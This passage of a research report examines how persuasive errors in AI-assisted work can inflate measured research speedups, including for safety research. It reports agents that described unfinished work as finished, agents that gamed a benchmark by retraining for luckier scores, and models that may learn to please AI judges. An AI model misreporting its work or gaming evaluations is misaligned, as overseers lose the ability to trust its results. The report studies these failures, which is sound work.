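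### Planting errors

The team can take outputs it has good reason to believe are correct, insert errors, and see how many of the altered outputs its reviewers accept. Reviewers should also get other outputs from the same set unaltered, to measure how often they accept correct work. They shouldn't know which outputs contain errors, or they will search harder than usual. Each review also has to cover a normal amount of work in the normal time. Reviewers in the Stanford study spent about half an hour on each proposal. At that rate, 400 reviews would take about 200 expert hours, plus the time needed to write convincing errors.

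Good planted errors are hard to write. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was too basic to distinguish the systems, so Litvak also deleted information, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. The best system then caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. One paper had lost both its preregistration details and its statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, but no system asked about either. Omissions matter for AI research because, in Greenblatt's experience, agents' reports often left out the parts of a job that the agents had skipped.

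*FLAWS* (2025) describes an automated way of planting errors, with several filters to remove those that are invalid or too easy. The filters kept 39% of the errors written by Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 7% of those written by GPT-5. A team that planted errors without such filters could easily conclude that its reviewers miss very little.

The team also has to decide how subtle the errors should be, and this choice largely determines the result. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal of a figure in the abstract, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. Most AI reviewers caught more of the blatant errors. The choice of reviewer mattered as much, since three leading models given the same prompt differed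 by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught. Zubeldia and colleagues put only four errors in each copy of a paper to keep it realistic, but they acknowledge that their mix of errors may not match that in real papers.

Mahmud made the most direct comparison of planted and natural errors. The test included two faulty versions of each of 42 chip designs, one with a planted error, such as a swapped operator, and one with an error that a language model had made while writing the design. The 12 AI reviewers gave 504 verdicts on each kind. They accepted the planted errors in 9 verdicts (1.8%) and the natural ones in 28 (5.6%). Mahmud suggests that natural errors are harder to catch because they sit inside code that a model generated to look right, while a planted error changes one visible symbol.

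*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) gives an example of such a natural error. Someone asks an AI system how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. The system counts the records that name the state in the location column and answers 2. The true answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago. The query runs and counts the matching records correctly, so a checker has no broken step to find. Someone planting an error in a right answer would probably have changed the number or damaged the query, which is easier to spot.

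If planted errors understated both false acceptance rates threefold in the invented example, as they did for chip designs, the correction would lower the speedup only from 3.0 to 2.8. The factor of three comes from small counts in one technical field and may not apply elsewhere. Litvak, Mahmud, and Zubeldia and colleagues also tested AI reviewers, and human experts may miss different things. Planted errors are most safely used to set a lower limit on the share of errors that reviewers miss. If reviewers miss 30% of the planted errors in AI-assisted work, they probably miss at least 30% of the natural ones. The invented team's speedup is then at most 2.5, provided that its false acceptance rate for unassisted work is right.

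Planted errors need careful checking too. In Mahmud's collection, six supposedly wrong designs worked correctly and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the errors that reviewers seemed to miss. In conceptual research, where people disagree about what counts as an error, a team may be unable to plant one that everyone would accept as wrong.

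### Mistakes that someone has already found

Papers withdrawn by their authors are a source of natural errors. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started from 6,018 preprints withdrawn because of critical errors. Automatic screening for comments that named a specific error left 2,190. A manual review then excluded more, including preprints whose errors a reader was unlikely to detect from the manuscript, such as a bug in the code. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 papers, and reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of them.

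Such collections take little work to use, because somebody else has already found the errors. But they omit errors that nobody has found, which are the ones reviewers are worst at catching, so they make reviewers look better than they are. Leaving out errors that don't show in the text adds to this bias. The errors are also mostly human ones from before AI assistance was common, so they can help estimate the rate for unassisted work but not the rate for AI-assisted work, which affects the speedup more in the example.

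Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an AI system questions from finished research that it hasn't seen, which would let a team collect natural AI errors and check them against known answers. They also propose giving an AI the notes, code and intermediate documents from a finished project and comparing how well it and people continue the work. To measure false acceptance, the team would need qualified reviewers who don't know the answers, unlike the graders in the shadow evaluations, who did.

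This measures the right thing, because the AI makes its own mistakes and writes them up in its own way, but it is expensive. At $3,000 in model credit per paper, the budget in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, 100 papers could cost up to $300,000 before anyone reviewed them. Few questions are suitable, and each stops being usable once its answer is online, unless the AI works without internet access. Bowkis and colleagues point out that older models can be tested on more finished research, because their training data ends earlier, but those models may also be less persuasive than the one the team uses.

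Finished projects aren't typical either. Researchers finish and publish work on the questions they managed to answer, so the test leaves out the ones they couldn't. The accepted answer can also be wrong, or an AI paper can reach a different conclusion that is also right. In conceptual research, a "finished" project may be one where the authors stopped arguing without settling the question.

### Checking a random sample

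A team can pick some of its own outputs at random and find out whether they are right. It can test a proposed idea by carrying it out, and a finished result by repeating the experiment or testing the claim on new data. The sample gives the share of right work directly, so the team doesn't need to estimate how often reviewers are wrong or use the correction formula.

Checking only accepted outputs takes less work and may be enough. In the invented example, 8.1 of the 16.5 accepted AI-assisted outputs are correct, as are 4.5 of the 5.5 accepted unassisted ones. Dividing 8.1 by 4.5 gives the true speedup of 1.8. This works because reviewers accept the same share of correct work in both groups. If they accepted only 70% of the correct AI-assisted outputs, the estimate would fall to 1.4. A team that suspects its reviewers of marking down AI-assisted work should therefore check some rejected outputs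 as well.

Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies routinely make a similar measurement. A company would take random subsets of AI-generated code changes, data analyses and records of training runs, and note who reviewed each one, what defects emerged, how serious they were and how long they took to find. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of this as low to moderate. Companies would have to track which parts of an output came from AI, and might not want to publish how often their reviewers fail. Researchers can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and some defects emerge only long after publication. Chan and colleagues also warn that existing checks may catch human errors better than AI errors, which would again make AI work look better than it is.

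The cost depends on the precision the team wants. Checking 50 outputs from each group would put the speedup between about 1.1 and 3.0. Checking 200 from each would narrow this to between about 1.4 and 2.3. Si and colleagues paid roughly $2,800 per idea for execution and review. At that rate, 100 checks would cost $280,000 and 400 would cost $1.1 million, excluding computing costs, and larger experiments would cost far more.

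A team can get more from a small sample by combining it with the ratings it already has. Suppose reviewers accepted 55% of the AI-assisted outputs in the sample, but only 30% were right. The team can then subtract 25 percentage points from the acceptance rate for all its AI-assisted work. A method called PPI++ refines this by giving the ratings less weight when they are poor predictors of which outputs are right. If they have no predictive value, it uses only the share of outputs found to be right in the sample. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 or 15 percentage points instead of 4.8. It was the best of the methods tested, but most of its ranges still missed the true value.

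The team must randomly select the outputs it checks. If it checks the most exciting ones, it will find more overrating than usual, and if it checks the ones that are easiest to test, it may find less. It should draw the sample before anyone has seen results or decided which projects to continue.

This method is the most trustworthy of those here when the relevant fact can be discovered, but it fails when it can't be. For example, nobody can test a random sample of arguments about how a future AI system will behave after release.

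### Adjusting for style

Another approach is to estimate how much presentation cues raise ratings and subtract that amount. With enough rated outputs, a team can fit a statistical model that predicts each rating from whether AI helped and from features such as length, number of equations and confidence of tone. The team can then compare AI-assisted and unassisted work as if their styles were the same. For example, if 1,000 extra words added half a point regardless of content, the team would take half a point off a report that was 1,000 words longer than average. Fiedler cites length-controlled AlpacaEval, a 2024 method that corrects for length when automatic evaluators rate AI models.

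Adjusting the ratings for length and polish is by far the cheapest option, since it needs only the texts and ratings the team already has. But a report may be longer because the researchers did more experiments, and the adjustment would then remove credit they had earned. If every AI-assisted report is polished and few of the others are, the team also can't separate the effect of polish from the effect of AI. It can fix both problems with an experiment, preparing a plain and a polished version of each report with the same claims and evidence, and giving the two versions to different reviewers. This requires paying for twice as many reviews and checking that the rewriting didn't change the content.

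If polish raises the ratings of wrong outputs more than right ones, subtracting its average effect from every rating leaves the wrong outputs overrated and the right ones underrated, even if that average is measured well. Ratings can also be inflated for reasons other than style. In the Stanford study, the ratings of AI proposals fell further than those of human proposals even though all the proposals were in one style. Adjusting for length and tone doesn't correct for invented evidence or an experiment left out of the report.

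For much conceptual work, none of these methods will produce a reliable false acceptance rate. The team can then report how the speedup changes with the rate. For the invented team, the speedup would fall from 3.0 to 0.75 as the false acceptance rate for AI-assisted work rose from 20% to 50%. Reporting that wide range is more honest than reporting only 3.0.

### What accepted errors cost later

The corrected speedup counts only correct outputs, but it doesn't show which ones are correct. The invented team would know that about half of its 16.5 accepted AI-assisted outputs were wrong, but not which ones, and other researchers would build on all of them.

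Suppose that each accepted wrong output wastes later work that would otherwise have produced half a right output. Without AI, the one accepted error reduces the year's 5 right outputs to the equivalent of 4.5. With AI, the 8.4 accepted errors reduce the 9 right outputs to the equivalent of 4.8. The speedup falls from 1.8 to about 1.1. If each error wasted the equivalent of 0.54 right outputs instead, the gain from AI would disappear.

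How much work an error wastes depends on the error. A false claim about one neuron may mislead a single follow-up project, which might also expose the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about AI agents that design the measures other research relies on. If an agent proposes a flawed test of honesty and reviewers accept it, the flaw affects every later project that tries to improve scores on that test, and the improved scores can make the research look more successful than it is.

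## Where inflated ratings could enter published speedup figures

The invented team estimated its speedup by counting the outputs its reviewers accepted. Most published figures measure something else, such as hours, lines of code or benchmark points, and some report only how much faster people feel they work. Persuasive errors can inflate a published figure only if it depends at some point on someone's opinion of the work.

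### Timing developers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a February update, METR (2026) reported results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools.

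| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

An 18% cut in task time is a speedup of about 1.2. Both later intervals include zero, so neither result by itself shows that AI helped.

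The developers in the first trial misjudged how long they had taken, which is a different mistake from overrating the quality of an output. A developer could know exactly how long a task took and still not notice that the AI's code was wrong. The gap of about 40 percentage points between belief and measurement therefore isn't an estimate of how much experts overrate AI research.

Developers in a timing trial recorded how long each task took, so any who mistook faulty AI code for finished work would still have recorded too short a time. Some developers in the second trial told METR that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote.

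METR thinks a bigger problem lowered its later speedup estimates. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even when paid, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. The trial therefore lost many of the developers and tasks that AI would have sped up most. METR believes AI was probably speeding these developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

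### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI, but they rely on people's own estimates. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much AI increased the value of respondents' work, and the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

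The two questions differ because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher might spend an hour using AI to build a dashboard that would otherwise have taken a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The speed question counts the whole week, while the value question counts only what the researcher's team or managers would find valuable. Value is therefore the better guide to research progress, but respondents can't estimate it without judging the work, so someone who doesn't know that an AI-written analysis is wrong will count it as valuable.

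METR looked at the seven respondents who had given at least two value estimates of ten times or more. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR checked only the most extreme answers, and it was looking for visibly more valuable work rather than hidden errors.

METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and adjusted their answers closer to the truth, but they may have overcorrected or had different kinds of work. Even if they adjusted correctly, they had learned from the trial to distrust their sense of time, which wouldn't help them notice false results.

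The sample is also unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and others came from its staff's professional networks. The median respondent recalled a 1.3x gain in value for March 2025, when METR's trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group.

AI companies have relied on smaller surveys of their own staff. According to METR, the surveys in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack. The news site gentic.news reports that the median respondent in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff estimated that they produced about four times their usual output with that model.

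In an outside review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) recommended that the staff surveys use a different framing, larger samples and more finely graded answers. METR wrote that, on the original report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) added that the overall argument had missed the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

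METR also suggests asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. This could reduce the error that the 2025 trial exposed, since managers wouldn't be estimating their own speed. But a manager who judges a safety team by its reports is in much the same position as a reviewer, so overrating could account for more of the estimated speedup.

### What the AI companies count

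Anthropic and OpenAI have also published figures from their internal records. Anthropic's come from a June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, and an index it introduced that September, which Reuters describes in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. OpenAI's come from *Research acceleration* (2026).

| Figure | What the company counted | Who judged the work |
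|---|---|---|
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | Tasks, by how much of each Claude does | A Claude model rated Claude's role, not the quality |
| Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code | Code | Whoever approved the code |
| Anthropic's engineers ship about 8 times as much code | Code | Whoever approved the code |
| Claude suggested a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time | Choices between two suggestions | Another Claude model |
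| OpenAI's agents work 3.1 days for each human workday | Running time | Nobody |
| OpenAI's agents succeed more often at researchers' tasks | Tasks with a known outcome | An AI classifier |

The 26% figure uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. As Mint explains in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of tasks Claude led rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but Claude didn't work fully autonomously on any of the measured tasks. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were.

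The index doesn't measure a speedup. If the 26% were a share of researchers' former working time, people now spent no time on that work, and AI saved no time elsewhere, the speedup would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. But people still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, so the true figure could be lower or higher.

Persuasive errors could raise the index in two ways. Greenblatt's agents often reported unfinished work as finished. If Anthropic's records contain similar reports, the Claude model that reads them could credit Claude with tasks that people later had to redo. Staff who overrate Claude's work may also give it more to do. The index would then correctly show Claude leading more of the research, even if the number of correct results hadn't changed.

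The merged-code figures are most similar to the invented team's count of accepted outputs, because code normally has to pass some review before a company merges it. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, which could pressure reviewers to approve code quickly. But tests and later failures expose many coding errors, so inflated ratings probably distort these figures less than they would distort a count of accepted safety papers.

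The comparison of next steps depends most directly on a judge's opinion. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Maker's Code*, Anthropic took real sessions in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. A separate Claude model judged whether the person or the AI had suggested the better next step. With 129 such moments, chance alone could move the 64% figure anywhere from about 56% to 72%. The greater concern is that a Claude judge may rate the kinds of suggestion Claude makes too highly. A plausible but mistaken suggestion could also win unless the judge was told which step worked in the end.

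OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It reports that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

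The classifier judged only tasks for which OpenAI could find a ground-truth outcome, and OpenAI excluded uncertain cases. This should keep many persuasive errors from counting as successes, but it also leaves out the work that is hardest to judge. Suppose that 60 of 100 tasks have clear outcomes and the agents succeed at 45 of them, or 75%. If they succeed at only 10 of the other 40, their true success rate is 55%. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its separate measures, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of what its agents produced.

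According to Globaia, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026, and estimated a roughly twofold speedup in progress. This second-hand figure measures how fast Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence about research that experts have to judge by reading.

### Safety research scored by measurement

Some safety research needs no expert ratings because a benchmark can score the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to fix ten known faults in small language models. The faults included flattery, deception and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules.

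Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier work, wrote a short paper describing a new training method, and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then tested the model on three to five benchmarks. The agents couldn't see the test questions and had to finish the paper before they knew the results.

The score was the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and 5% on a third would score 20% (the cube root of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05), compared with 28% for an ordinary average. A method that brought no improvement on one of the benchmarks would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing a fault on only one benchmark.

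Under this system, the quality of a paper's writing doesn't affect the score, because the program evaluates the trained model instead. Opinion still affects scores on some of the benchmarks, where AI judges grade the free-form answers. A trained model might learn to give answers that sound safe to such a judge.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on benchmarks the agents had not been told about. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method did better on the hidden benchmark than no treatment. They then ran Petri, in which one AI invents conversations to provoke the fault and a judge scores the worst behaviour. The treated models did better in almost every comparison, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

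For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't improve them. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities.

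The agents also had many more attempts. Their result is the best of roughly 150 methods, so selection probably inflated it through lucky scores, just as selecting the best of 100 drafts inflated its rating through reviewers' mistakes. Some agents tried to exploit this. Chen and colleagues identified 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those just retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The hidden benchmarks and Petri guard against this inflation because the agents weren't optimising for either.

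The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. This ratio of nearly 40 is not a reliable measure of AI's relative productivity, because it leaves out the cost of training the models and compares many attempts with one. The study shows that agents can find useful fixes for measurable faults, but it does not show how much faster a human safety team would work with them.

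Even correctly scored results on one test can be misleading. Chen and colleagues found that fixes developed on a single benchmark didn't generalise. Their check on general abilities was also rough, usually detecting only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten treated models, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers also didn't test whether the fixes would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

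In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 developed training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's alignment score on Petri to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. This time Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so the result is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher, another 2026 project, worked on methods for training a strong model on a weaker model's answers. The usual measure is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers. If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers three quarters of the gap. gentic.news reports that the automated system recovered 97%, compared with about 23% for two human researchers. Experts' opinions can't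 inflate this score, but calculating it requires questions with known answers. Such research is meant for supervising AI on questions that people can't answer, where the same method might work less well.

### Comparing safety and capability research

Chan and colleagues write that it is unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and others, and they propose several ways to find out. The last column of the table describes how overrating could affect each one.

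| Measure | Comparison between fields | How overrating could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Scores on safety and capability tasks | Graders may overrate answers to safety tasks |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Results of each kind of team in both fields | Graders may overrate work that AI helped produce |
| Staff surveys | Reported gains on different teams | Staff may not know which of their results are wrong |
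| Staff numbers and performance | Size and performance of different teams | Accepted errors may count towards a team's targets |

Chan and colleagues consider tests and surveys the easiest to carry out. They rate trials as moderately feasible, because companies would have to recruit skilled people and agree on how they may work with AI. Existing tests mostly cover software engineering, so they call for more tests of safety work such as interpretability. However, a safety test without an answer key will need expert graders, so it will have the same problem as the invented team.

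Surveys could also overstate how much AI helps safety research relative to capability research. Suppose AI helps a capability team and a safety team equally and gives both the same number of wrong results. The capability team finds most of its errors within days, when a benchmark score fails to improve, and lowers its estimate of how much AI helps. The safety team finds few of its errors, so it reports a larger gain.

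The only estimate here from a safety researcher about their own field is informal. It comes from *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a post by an interpretability researcher whose team works on breaking a model's weights into simpler parts. The team spent much of its time trying many settings on toy models, studying the results and adjusting the method. The researcher thought AI might already have made the latest month or two 1.5 to 2 times as productive as a year earlier, and that better tools for AI agents could raise that to between 3 and 5 times, even if the models stopped improving.

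Two months later, the author lowered the forecast for the team's current work to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so experiments that had taken less than an hour now took more than three hours, and the measures of success had become less clear. The researchers had to spend more time deciding which experiments were worth running.

These are one person's guesses, and a commenter doubted that even the tedious parts would be easy to automate. But the revision suggests AI may help less when results are slower and harder to interpret. The author also imagined people reviewing a list of results and ideas chosen by AI. If the AI chose the most convincing results instead of the soundest, persuasive errors could become more common in what they review.

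### No measured speedup for conceptual work

No published study appears to measure how much AI speeds up conceptual safety research while independently checking the quality of the results. METR's survey included researchers but didn't verify their output, and Chen and colleagues tested only faults that a benchmark can measure. Kirgis and colleagues had experts grade open-ended papers but didn't compare researchers working with and without AI.

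A trial could randomly assign researchers to write safety arguments with or without AI, but someone would still have to decide which arguments were right. The trial could use questions that are conceptual now but that experiments may settle within a few years, as happened with the 2018 proposal to supervise AI through debate. The researchers would record their conclusions in advance, and later evidence would show which were right. By then, the measured speedup would be from models that were several years old, and the trial would leave out questions that no experiment ever settles.
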